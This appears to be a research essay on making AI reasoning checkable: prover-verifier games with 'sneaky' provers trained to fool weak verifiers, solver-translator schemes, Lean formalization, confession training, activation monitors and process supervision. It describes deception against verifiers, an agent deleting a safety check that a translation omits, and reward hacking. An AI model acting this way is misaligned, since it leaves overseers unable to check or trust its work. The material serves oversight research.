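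At the theorem's equilibrium, the helpful prover answers every problem correctly, so there is no legibility tax. Any tax in practice must come from the limits of the models or from differences between the training and the idealized game.

### One round of training

The prover and verifier both came from the GPT-4 family. In the main runs, the verifier's pretraining used about a thousandth as much compute as the prover's. Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 synthetic problems to a standard set of grade-school word problems and split the combined set in half so that the two models never trained on the same problem.

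At the start of each round, the researchers train the verifier to score right solutions above wrong solutions to the same problem. They collect these solutions from the starting prover and the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones. They then train the prover by reinforcement learning, randomly assigning it a helpful or sneaky role for each problem. They prompt the sneaky prover to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, without pointing it out. The round ends once the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's right ones. The researchers add those wrong solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round, when both models start again from their original weights.

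The reward in the main runs departs from the theorem. For each problem and role, the prover writes a batch of solutions, and the researchers subtract the batch's average score from each score. A solution above the average earns the difference if it fits the role and loses the same amount if it doesn't. Every other solution gets −1, whether it fits or not. The table applies this rule to four helpful-role solutions with made-up scores; real scores can be any number. The last column uses another reward the researchers tried, which follows the theorem's conditions more closely.

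| Solution | Verifier's score | Score minus average | Reward in the main runs | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and convincing | 2.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | 2.0 |
| Wrong but fairly convincing | 1.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −2 |
| Right but unconvincing | 0.4 | −0.6 | −1 | 0.4 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | 0.4 | −0.6 | −1 | −2 |

In the main runs, the helpful prover earns more reward for a wrong solution that scores slightly above average than for a right one that the verifier finds unconvincing. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately prioritized convincingness because the alternative reward trained badly. They suspect that under the alternative, the helpful and sneaky provers quickly settled into different styles, which let the verifier separate right from wrong without following the mathematics. Late in training with that reward, a very small model could still tell helpful solutions from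 sneaky ones. In the main runs, it could tell them apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round but hardly at all in the last. The reward that made the verifier learn to check may therefore have made the prover somewhat less accurate.

### Accuracy against legibility

For comparison, the researchers trained the same starting model solely to get the right final answer, which gave the highest accuracy. The solutions grew longer as the model began solving each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. After about 8,000 training steps, many solutions reached the maximum length and accuracy fell sharply.

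Kirchner and colleagues then had 75 contractors judge solutions from each model. The contractors had 45 seconds per solution and could not use paper, a calculator or the internet. Each worked for at most four hours, saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, and got no feedback on whether their judgments were correct. The researchers collected 15,983 judgments and excluded four contractors who did no better than chance.

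People judged the correctness-only model's solutions more slowly and less accurately than the starting model's, making nearly twice as many errors according to OpenAI. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge over the rounds, and by the end people judged them as well as the starting model's. By then the prover was also much more accurate than the starting model, though less accurate than the correctness-only model. OpenAI says checkability training kept half of the accuracy gained by training only for correctness. Kim and Lee later put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the correctness-only model's at 80%. If both summaries are right, the starting model solved about 40% of the problems.

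The starting model had already trained on human-written derivations, so its solutions were fairly readable before the experiment. The human study therefore shows that checkability training can keep solutions readable while the model becomes more accurate. It is weaker evidence that such training can make solutions easier to check than they were at the start.

The study's scoring may also have made the correctness-only model look less legible than it was to a reader who only wanted to know if the answer was right. The study told contractors to judge whether the whole solution was valid, but its training data counted a solution as correct if the final answer was. If it used the same labels to score contractors, it would have marked them wrong for rejecting a garbled argument with a right answer, even though rejecting it might be sensible. The study also left out problems on which a model's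 sampled solutions were all right or all wrong. The problems that remain for a stronger model may be harder, and human accuracy on the correctness-only model's solutions fell most on problems that model couldn't reliably solve.

### Convincing mistakes

The sneaky prover's early solutions contained several obvious mistakes, but later ones were mostly sound, with a single flaw. In one from the third round, two roommates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. A gallon of paint costs \$50 and covers 400 square feet, so they need 2.875 gallons and must buy three, at \$75 each. The sneaky solution's only error is to give the result of the division as 3.25, which leads it to round up to four gallons and conclude that each roommate pays \$100.

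As training went on, the verifier became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues tested this with new provers trained only to find convincing wrong solutions, using three different rewards. After the initial round, none of them succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size. Two of the three could still exploit a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size until the fourth round.

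There is much less evidence about whether people became harder to fool. In an earlier pilot, ten contractors had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. They caught a fairly large share of the sneaky solutions, but the share fell over the rounds. The researchers warn that learning or fatigue may have affected this result. Fatigue could explain the drop, but learning can't easily do so because it would normally raise accuracy. If the drop is real, it fits the design of the game, since the verifier is trained on each new kind of deception and the human readers aren't. The main study supports the claim that helpful solutions stayed easy for people to judge, but it does not show that the method protects people from an AI that is trying to mislead them.

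### Verifiers that are too weak or too strong

Training went similarly with verifiers between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's size. With a verifier a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and produced weak provers that wrote badly. When asked for the age of Shawna's father, one of these provers wrote sentence after sentence about introducing "useful notations" and then answered that he had paid 385 dollars. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a verifier this limited may be unable to check the work at all.

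Using a verifier as large as the prover failed in a different way. The provers were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier didn't become more robust over the rounds. The researchers suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. An equally capable verifier may also follow text that people can't, so training wouldn't push the prover to write more simply. They add that they didn't tune the training separately for each size, so better settings might have made some of these runs succeed.

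The size result suggests that a stronger AI checker is not always a better stand-in for a human overseer during training. But "size" here means pretraining compute, and nobody knows where a person given 45 seconds to check a solution would fall on that scale.

### Whether the solution changed

Training changed some final answers, since the models differed in accuracy. It also changed the method, at least in the correctness-only model, which started solving each problem several times. But in the samples for the Shawna problem, checkability training changed only the wording. Kirchner and colleagues didn't compare the trained models' methods on the same problems, so we can't tell from their results how much of the lost accuracy came from a change of method.

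One plausible explanation is that the repetition helped the model, which can catch its own mistakes by solving a problem in several ways. But a reader with 45 seconds then has several times as much to read, and removing the repetition for the reader also removes reasoning that helped the model. Kirchner and colleagues say that their estimate of the tradeoff may be "overly pessimistic" because the same text had to serve both the model and the reader. Kim and Lee agree that a main cause of the tax may have been that the model had nowhere to reason before starting the proof.

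Other features of the training could have lowered accuracy without making anything easier to read. The helpful and sneaky provers shared weights, and the helpful one got worse at the end of each round, possibly because the sneaky one was being trained to give wrong solutions. People judged solutions from those final checkpoints. The reward also favored convincing solutions over correct ones, as the table shows.

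The stricter completeness condition also fails to distinguish wrong solutions from correct ones that the verifier rejects. Suppose one prover solves 80% of problems and the verifier accepts all of its correct solutions, while another solves every problem but the verifier rejects 20% of its solutions. Both fail completeness on 20% of the problems, although the first needs better mathematics and the second needs better explanations.

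The comparison with the correctness-only model depends partly on when that model's training stopped. An earlier checkpoint would have been less accurate but easier to read, and Kirchner and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose a checkpoint. The 20-point gap is therefore best read as the difference between two particular training runs. It doesn't show that checkable solutions to grade-school problems have to be wrong more often, which would be surprising for problems this simple.

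The researchers tested only one dataset, whose problems are easy and have fairly standard solutions. The method also needs known answers to train on, and tasks where the conclusion can be justified in words. People can recognize a face, for example, without being able to explain how they know whose it is. For tasks without known answers, the researchers hope a model would keep the habit of legible writing it learned on tasks with known answers, but they didn't test this.

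### Repeating the experiment with smaller models

Kim and Lee reproduced the joint training in 2026 with openly available models, and again found that it produced a less accurate model than training only for correctness. On 1,024 test problems, the base model got 9.6% right, a model trained only for correctness got 57.0%, and the jointly trained prover got 22.3%. Joint training therefore achieved about a quarter of the improvement that correctness-only training did, compared with half in the original study.

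The two figures aren't directly comparable. The prover, Llama 2, had 7 billion parameters and the verifier had 1.5 billion, about a fifth as many, which is far above the range of relative sizes that had worked at OpenAI. Kim and Lee also gave the sneaky prover the right answer, changed how the reward was scaled, and stopped in the fourth round, when the sneaky prover failed to catch up with the helpful one. As in the original, the helpful prover's accuracy began to fall partway through training. Kim and Lee ran no human study, so the reproduction supports the finding that accuracy falls but doesn't test whether people find the results easier to judge.

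In another 2026 paper, *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues found a way to make reasoning easier to follow without losing accuracy. They trained small open models on 40 kinds of automatically graded puzzle. To measure whether the written reasoning was sufficient, they removed its answer and gave the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, which worked out the answer once with the original question and once without. The reasoning counted as sufficient if the two answers agreed. Training for correctness alone lowered this measure on 17 of the 40 tasks, so it often makes reasoning less usable to a reader.

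When Yu and colleagues added the measure to the reward, sufficiency rose and accuracy stayed about the same as with correctness-only training. The gain held under a stricter version of the measure that also removed restatements of the question. This is good evidence that making solutions easier to check doesn't have to reduce accuracy, but Yu and colleagues asked less of the model than Kirchner and colleagues did, because they deliberately used a strong verifier and had no sneaky prover trying to fool it. The measure also rewards agreement between the two answers even when both are wrong, so a clear argument for a wrong answer can get full marks.

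Their results also suggest that a tax is more likely when the model needs its written reasoning to reach the answer, as the correctness-only model in the OpenAI experiment may have needed its repeated solutions. On tasks where the reasoning ended up both insufficient and unimportant to the model's answer, a model trained to answer without written reasoning did about as well. Rewriting text that a model doesn't rely on shouldn't reduce its accuracy.

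*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) suggests a mild tradeoff between a model's accuracy and how much its reasoning helps weaker models. The study collected about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 existing open models, gave much weaker models increasingly long portions of each one, and recorded how often the weaker models could finish the problem. The stronger models' accuracy correlated weakly and negatively with how much their reasoning helped (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 and ranked eleventh in how much its reasoning helped. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was third in accuracy, ranked first.

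These models differ in many ways besides how their developers trained them to write, so the correlation can't show that accuracy causes poor legibility. Roytburg and colleagues measured how well weak models could continue correct reasoning, whereas the contractors had to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The two abilities seem to be related in mathematics and logic, where the measure helped predict how well weak monitors could verify a chain of thought, but less closely related in reasoning that relies on facts.

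### Code and harder subjects

Hammond and Adam-Day applied prover-verifier training to code. They took human-written solutions to programming problems and had a model insert a subtle bug into half of them, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, which had to decide whether each program was correct. The best protocols let the verifier question the prover over several turns. After eight rounds of training, they improved the verifier's accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone.

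Part of that advantage came from how they had trained the verifier on its own. It initially rejected too many programs, and training it only on its own correct verdicts made this worse. When they sometimes replaced its verdict with the true label, its accuracy rose considerably without any prover. The experiment also can't reveal a legibility tax, because the prover only discusses a fixed program and never writes one. It measures how much a trained explanation helps a weak checker.

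Work on harder mathematics has mostly tried to build better checkers. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), mathematicians scored written proofs as complete, slightly flawed or fundamentally wrong, and reinforcement learning trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and score it. The verifier was built from a recent large model of the same generation as the one that wrote the proofs, so the project doesn't test whether a much weaker reader could follow them. *SPC* (2025) uses a "sneaky generator" to turn correct reasoning steps into subtly wrong ones, and a critic that starts from the same base model learns to find them. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested using their own sneaky prover this way. This improves the critic but puts no pressure on the model that writes the solutions to make them clearer.

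The closest test of soundness in a harder subject involves no training. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the right answers to 198 graduate-level science questions and instructions to defend wrong ones, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could question it for up to 12 rounds. Haiku accepted 12 of the wrong answers (6.1%). When Sonnet was also told that Haiku was a smaller model and to keep up a convincing defense, Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%). These rates cover only two ways of deceiving Haiku, and a prover trained against the same verifier for thousands of steps, as OpenAI's sneaky provers were, would probably find more.

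## Solving first and translating afterwards

OpenAI's provers had to find the answer and argue for it in the same text, which may have made them less accurate. Kim and Lee separate the two tasks. A solver, trained only for correctness and then frozen, finds the answer. A translator then reads the problem and the solver's working and writes a version of the solution for the verifier to check.

### The decoupled game

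In its faithful role, the translator should keep the solver's answer, and in its sneaky role it should argue for a wrong one. The sneaky translator also receives the correct answer, since otherwise it would have to solve the problem to know which answer to avoid. The verifier trains on text from both roles.

For a problem $x$, let $s$ be the solver's solution, $t$ the faithful translation of $s$, and $t'$ the sneaky translation. As before, $c(x,z)$ is 1 if the final answer in text $z$ is right, and $v(x,z)$ is the verifier's score for $z$. Let $m(s,t)$ be 1 if $s$ and $t$ have the same final answer and 0 otherwise. Completeness and soundness are as Kim and Lee define them, so the solver's mistakes don't count against completeness.

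The verifier's loss has the same form as in the OpenAI game. The translator's average reward is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[r(v(x,t),\,m(s,t))\bigr]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[r(v(x,t'),\,1-c(x,t'))\bigr],$$

where $r$ meets the same two conditions as in the OpenAI game.

Kim and Lee prove that the players are at a verifier-led equilibrium exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer and both completeness and soundness hold. The proof is similar to the one for the OpenAI game, except for a new step showing that the translator keeps the answer. If the faithful translator changed the solver's answer, it could get a higher reward by keeping that answer instead.

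The theorem doesn't depend on the solver's accuracy, so an equilibrium no longer requires a model that solves every problem. But like the OpenAI theorem, it doesn't show that a weak verifier could check the translations, or that every right answer has a translation such a verifier could follow.

### What the experiment measured

Kim and Lee used the same small open models as in their reproduction of joint training, with Llama 2 as both solver and translator. They sampled 16 solver solutions for each of 16,000 problems, gave half the problems to the translator and half to the verifier, and ran eight rounds. The table adds results for the translated solutions to the earlier results on 1,024 test problems from GSM8K-Aug, an enlarged collection of grade-school word problems.

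| Model | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Jointly trained prover | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and the difference between 57.0% and 56.9% is a single problem, so the legibility tax almost disappears by this measure.

This result is not very surprising, because the prompt gives the translator the solver's final answer and tells it to end with that answer, so accuracy could fall only if the translator disobeyed. The experiment shows that a small model can keep copying an answer reliably while training for the verifier's approval changes the rest of the text. The evidence that the rest of the text became easier to check is weak. Kim and Lee ran no human study here either. They observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, and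 that the sneaky translator needed more training in the second round than in the first to find convincing wrong solutions, which suggests a more robust verifier. They don't report how often the final verifier accepts right translations and rejects wrong ones. In a preliminary run with a verifier a third of the size, they saw little improvement in legibility.

The comparison with the jointly trained prover is also hard to interpret. That prover had no room to reason before its proof, which Kim and Lee acknowledge, whereas the translator starts from a finished solution. A fairer baseline would let the joint prover write a private draft first, but they leave that experiment for later. Until someone runs it, we can't attribute the gap of nearly 35 points to freezing the solver, because some or most of it may come from having a draft.

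Translation also takes extra computing for every problem, because the system writes two texts instead of one. If the translation is about as long as the solution, the computing needed for writing doubles. By Leike's measure, that is a tax of roughly 100%, even though accuracy hasn't fallen.

### When the frozen answer is wrong

The solver got 43% of the test problems wrong. On those problems, the translator should keep the wrong answer and the verifier should reject it. Completeness doesn't apply here, but soundness requires the verifier to give a score of zero to any text that ends in the wrong answer. With a perfect verifier, the overseer would see about 57 of every 100 answers accepted and 43 rejected, and would know which problems still need work.

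The reward in the theorem encourages the faithful translator to make the solver's answer convincing even when it is wrong, which is the sneaky translator's job. This does no harm at equilibrium, because no wrong answer can convince the verifier. With an imperfect verifier, the same reward would train the translator to make the solver's errors look sound.

Kim and Lee used a different reward in training. The translator writes four versions of each solution, and the researchers rescale the verifier's scores to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The table shows their rule applied to made-up scores for four versions that all keep the solver's answer.

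| Rescaled score | Reward if the solver is right | Reward if the solver is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| +1.4 | +1.4 | −1.4 |
| +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| −0.2 | −2 | −2 |
| −1.4 | −2 | −2 |

When the solver is wrong, the version that gets the highest reward is only slightly more convincing than average. The least convincing versions, which may be those that leave the error easy to see, still get the lowest reward. None of four rescaled scores can exceed about 1.7, so the penalty for being very convincing is always smaller than the flat penalty of 2. The rule therefore discourages the most persuasive defenses of a wrong answer, but it doesn't reward a translation for exposing the mistake. Giving higher rewards for lower scores in the last column would reward that. Both rules require known answers, because the trainer has to know that the solver was wrong.

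Freezing the solver prevents training from changing its solutions, but selection can still change which solutions the overseer uses. If she responds to a rejection by asking the solver for new solutions until the verifier accepts one, she is selecting for checkability as well as correctness, and the solutions she uses may differ from the ones the solver would normally give.

### The same answer with a different derivation

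The method's main weakness is that it constrains only the final answer. Kim and Lee prompt the translator to use exactly the same reasoning as the solver, but the reward doesn't depend on whether it does.

One of the paper's samples shows the problem. A librarian records 42 books borrowed yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The solver multiplies 42 by 3 to get 126, adds 42 and answers 168. Before training, the translator writes out all these steps at length. After eight rounds, it calculates 126 and then gives the answer as 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translator from the same round also calculates 126, but gives 126 as the answer. To tell which is right, a reader has to remember that the question asked about both days and do the missing addition.

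Kim and Lee present the shorter text as an improvement, and the verifier may have been able to fill in the addition. A single sample can't show how often this happens. But the translator gets no extra reward for restoring a missing step once the verifier accepts the solution without it.

For some purposes, the translator's freedom to write a new derivation is an advantage. Suppose the solver finds the smallest number with some property by trying thousands of cases, and the translator finds a short algebraic proof for the same number. If the translator had to keep the solver's method, the overseer would have to follow thousands of cases. Because the translator only has to keep the answer, she can check the short proof instead, which is enough if she only wants to know whether the number is right.

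However, the new proof is poor evidence about the solver. If the solver had copied the number from a leaked answer key, the translator could still have written the same proof, and the overseer might then trust the solver on a problem that isn't in the key.

The gap matters more when the output is an action or a program. Say an AI agent makes a program faster by rewriting a loop and deleting a safety check. A translator that explains only the new loop has preserved the program and said nothing false, but the overseer doesn't learn about the deleted check. The AI's motives are even harder to check. An AI might recommend that a company give it access to a server, and the business case may be sound whatever led the AI to recommend it. The overseer can confirm that the access would be useful and still not know what the AI would do with it.

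### Theorems in a form that a computer can check

Mathematicians now have large examples of this kind of translation. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Its checker only applies fixed rules, so it can verify a proof without the mathematical insight needed to find it.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish two tasks. In the first, the theorem's statement is already in Lean, and the AI succeeds if it turns the written argument into any proof that Lean accepts. In the second, the AI has to translate every definition, statement and proof without changing its meaning. The first task fixes the final answer, as Kim and Lee's reward does, and the second also fixes the method. Success at the first doesn't show that the written proof was correct, since the AI may have changed the argument to make Lean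 accept it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen report such a mismatch between OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and its Lean counterpart.

They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result concerns all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out translating a particular paper faithfully, especially if its authors can say what they meant.

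A proof's method can change considerably while the theorem stays the same, as happened with Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's AI, Claude, wrote a complete Lean proof in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, whereas Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) used AI agents to compare parts of the code with the papers behind it. The final statement is correct, and the proof follows the broad classical strategy of assuming a counterexample, building a particular curve from it, and showing that the curve would require an object that doesn't exist.

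The intermediate results don't always match the papers. Some cover only the curves that arise in this proof instead of the general case. In one place, the source Asher consulted defines a "modular" curve by several equivalent geometric properties, while the Lean code defines it by the existence of a certain function whose coefficients match numbers attached to the curve. Deriving the geometric definition from this one requires another theorem, which Asher didn't find in the code. He found no mathematical error in either version. Readers can rely on the Lean proof that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but Lean hasn't necessarily checked every general theorem in the papers.

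Sometimes the translation leaves out the main theorem. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard looks at 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its headline theorem in Lean is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

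Someone therefore has to compare the two statements, which can be hard. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it omits the condition that the numbers be positive, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. An expert sees the problem immediately in a theorem this short. But the Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. As of November 2026, Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of these definitions.

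He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Lean accepted a proof of it. This is good evidence against a faulty definition that leaves a group off the list, because the theorem would then be false and Lean would reject any proof. It is weaker evidence against a definition that is too broad, because a longer list makes it easier to prove that every group is on it.

Translating a proof into Lean also doesn't make it legible to people, since nobody is going to read 13 million lines. Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory when he first tried to check the Fermat proof, and he finished only after Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, as he recounts on Xena. An overseer who relies on Lean needs to understand the statement, trust the checker and have enough computing power, but she doesn't need to follow the argument.

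### When the original can't survive translation

A sound checker never accepts a false step, however the translator words it. If the original argument contains one, the translator has to find a different argument or give up. This happened with the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof covers roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that put the proof into Lean in 24 days.

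The work exposed many errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as typing mistakes, wrong table entries and missing conditions, which a human reader would usually correct without noticing. But the team also had to resolve 34 departures from the published record that were more serious. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an important claim in Walter's 1986 proof of that theorem fails for the group PSL₂(49).

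Rewriting could not have fixed that proof, because a counterexample exists. The team filled the gap by proving a new result with the group theorists Lyons and Solomon, building on Solomon's work from 1976. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues call this an alternative route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Cook (2026) points out in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem itself was true all along. Translation therefore changed part of the method but left the final answer the same.

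Kim and Lee's reward would count this as a perfect translation because the answer is the same. It would also have given full credit to a translator that repaired the proof without mentioning it, leaving other mathematicians still citing the faulty step. Axiom says it will release its list of errata. Such a list makes a translation much more useful to anyone who relies on the original, but a reward based only on the final answer gives no credit for writing one.

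With software, translation can force a change in the final answer. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports on a joint project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing can show that a program crashes but not that it never will. The project turned these tests into formal statements that no input below a certain size causes a crash, which Claude had to prove.

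A program that can crash can't be proved crash-free. For a library without crashing bugs, Claude could leave the code alone and add a proof, as a certifying algorithm adds a witness to its answer. Where it found a bug, someone had to patch the code first. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One of these bugs, in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, let certain inputs overflow a buffer. The solution here, the program, changed because the original lacked the property the overseer wanted to check.

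In these cases, requiring a proof made the work better. Replacing a program that crashes with one that doesn't has no drawback except the labor, so the usual worry that checkability reduces accuracy doesn't apply. There could still be a drawback if a developer replaced a correct program with a slower one because the original was too complicated to prove safe.

The proofs also don't establish that the library is secure. They cover 239 test entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes and a simplified model of the processor and operating system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A program that never crashes can still send data to the wrong place. To rule that out, the overseer needs a proof of a different property, which she has to think of first. According to OpenNET, Claude did prove one broader claim, that the Linux kernel's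 implementation of zlib compression matches its published specification.

### A confession after the answer

Another approach is to ask the model for a second text that reports what is wrong with its answer instead of justifying it. Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). After the model answers, they ask it for a confession of how well it followed the letter and spirit of its instructions. They reward the confession only for honesty, and this reward does not affect the reward for the answer.

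The separation is meant to let the model admit misbehavior without losing reward. If the agent in the earlier example deletes a safety check and the grader of its program doesn't notice, the program still gets full marks, and the agent can earn a second reward by admitting the deletion. If one reward covered both texts, an admission might lower the score for the program, and training would discourage admissions. In the grid for hidden and open hacks, the method aims to reveal hacks, but it puts no direct pressure on the model to stop misbehaving.

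Joglekar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 this way. When the model lied or left out shortcomings in its main answer, it often admitted this in the confession, and training made the confessions modestly more honest. The researchers expect the method to work as long as admitting misbehavior is an easier way to get the reward than covering it up, which depends on the grader. If the grader can't find out about the deleted check, a false "I followed every instruction" may get as much reward as an honest confession.

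A confession can also include only what the model is able to report, so it misses mistakes the model hasn't detected, and the overseer still needs some way to check the answer. The same model writes both the answer and the confession, so training on one may affect the other even though the rewards are separate. Using separate models for reasoning and output reduces this effect.

### Turning internal activity into text

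A model can leave things out of any text it writes, including proofs, translations and confessions. Researchers can instead try to read its computation directly. A language model processes its input in layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that his team at Anthropic is giving more attention to monitors that inspect activations because, as models improve, more of their thinking may happen internally without appearing in the text. He reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

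A related tool, the Jacobian lens, lists concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Researchers average these tables over many positions in many texts to get one fixed conversion for each layer, then use it to turn that layer's activations into words. If a model answered the librarian problem with only "168" but had calculated 126 along the way, a good lens could show "126" at a middle layer, even though the model never wrote that number.

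The averaging causes problems because some positions give very noisy results. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts the activations into clusters, fits a conversion for each cluster and combines the conversions with learned weights. The weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. The new version also filters out spurious words. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original did, though they present this as an early result.

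These tools leave the model as it is, so they don't reduce its accuracy, and nobody has trained the readout to be convincing. That gives them an advantage over a translator for finding hidden side effects or motives. They are less useful for checking an answer, because a list of concepts isn't an argument. The overseer can't tell from seeing "126" at a middle layer whether 168 is right. The readout is also an approximation and has errors. If the word "test" appears while an agent is editing code, the agent may be planning to cheat on the tests or only reading a file that mentions them.

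## Rewarding approved steps instead of final results

Translations and confessions come after the model has done its work. Process supervision acts earlier by rewarding the steps of a solution, either alone or along with the final result, while outcome supervision rewards only the result. In this section, "solution" means the method, which is either the written steps of a derivation or the actions an agent takes.

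### One solution scored both ways

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) includes an example in which one of their models has to work out how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days. He changes his mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The model multiplies 3 by 2 to get 6 masks a day. It then writes that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies 6 by 2 and gets the correct answer, 12.

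| Part of the solution | Outcome supervision | Process supervision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day | not scored | correct |
| "2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 | not scored | incorrect |
| Final answer: 12 | correct | incorrect, because it follows a mistake |

Outcome supervision gives this solution full marks, so training makes such reasoning more common. Process supervision penalizes it from the second step on. The model could fix that step by writing that Tyrion needs masks for two days, which changes the wording but not the calculation. If the solution had instead contained two wrong calculations that canceled out, the model would have needed a different method.

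### The first comparisons

Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of supervision on grade-school word problems, using a model with 70 billion parameters. The most outcome-based version learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer, while the most process-based version imitated solutions written by people. Each version then generated 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model (a second model trained to score solutions) chose one. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether the final answer is right, and a process reward model learns to predict whether the steps so far are correct.

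| How the solver learned | How one solution was chosen | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| From right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| From human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| From right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| From human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| From human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
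| From human solutions, then process scores | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two solvers were about equally accurate, but the one trained on right answers made many more mistakes in the steps leading to them. The figures in the last column are noisy. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both human raters had to find an error and 31.7% if one was enough.

The outcome reward model was trained on final-answer labels, but its predictions agreed with them only 77% of the time, compared with 85% for human labels of the steps. This may be because recognizing a correct step is easier than working out the answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that mathematics is a favorable case, because wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. An assistant rewarded for user satisfaction might earn more reward by manipulating its users.

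*Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), used harder competition problems and far more data. People labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and the researchers released the labels as PRM800K. A process reward model trained on them scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. Choosing the highest-scoring solution gave the right answer on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model reached 72.9% with 100 solutions to choose from, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

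The two reward models were trained on different data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models, using the large process reward model in place of human labelers. Process supervision performed better than outcome supervision at every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues think Uesato and colleagues found similar accuracy for the two methods because the earlier study had collected relatively few step labels.

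### Choosing a solution and training the solver

Lightman and colleagues used the step scores only to choose which of the solver's solutions the overseer received, so the solver wrote the same solutions it would have written without the reward model. If 5 of its 100 solutions to a problem are sound, a better scorer is more likely to pick one of the 5, but it can't increase the number of sound solutions. Training the solver on the scores might, but it also rewards the solver for finding steps that fool the scorer, whereas selection can only pick up misleading steps that the solver writes anyway.

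Uesato and colleagues measured both uses. For the solver that had imitated human solutions, replacing the majority vote with the process reward model cut wrong answers from 22.3% to 14.1%. Also training the solver on process scores lowered this only to 12.9%. Training had a larger effect when the solver wrote a single solution, without selection. The error rate then fell from 41.1% to 34.4%, about the same as after training on right answers (35.0%).

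### The claim of a negative alignment tax

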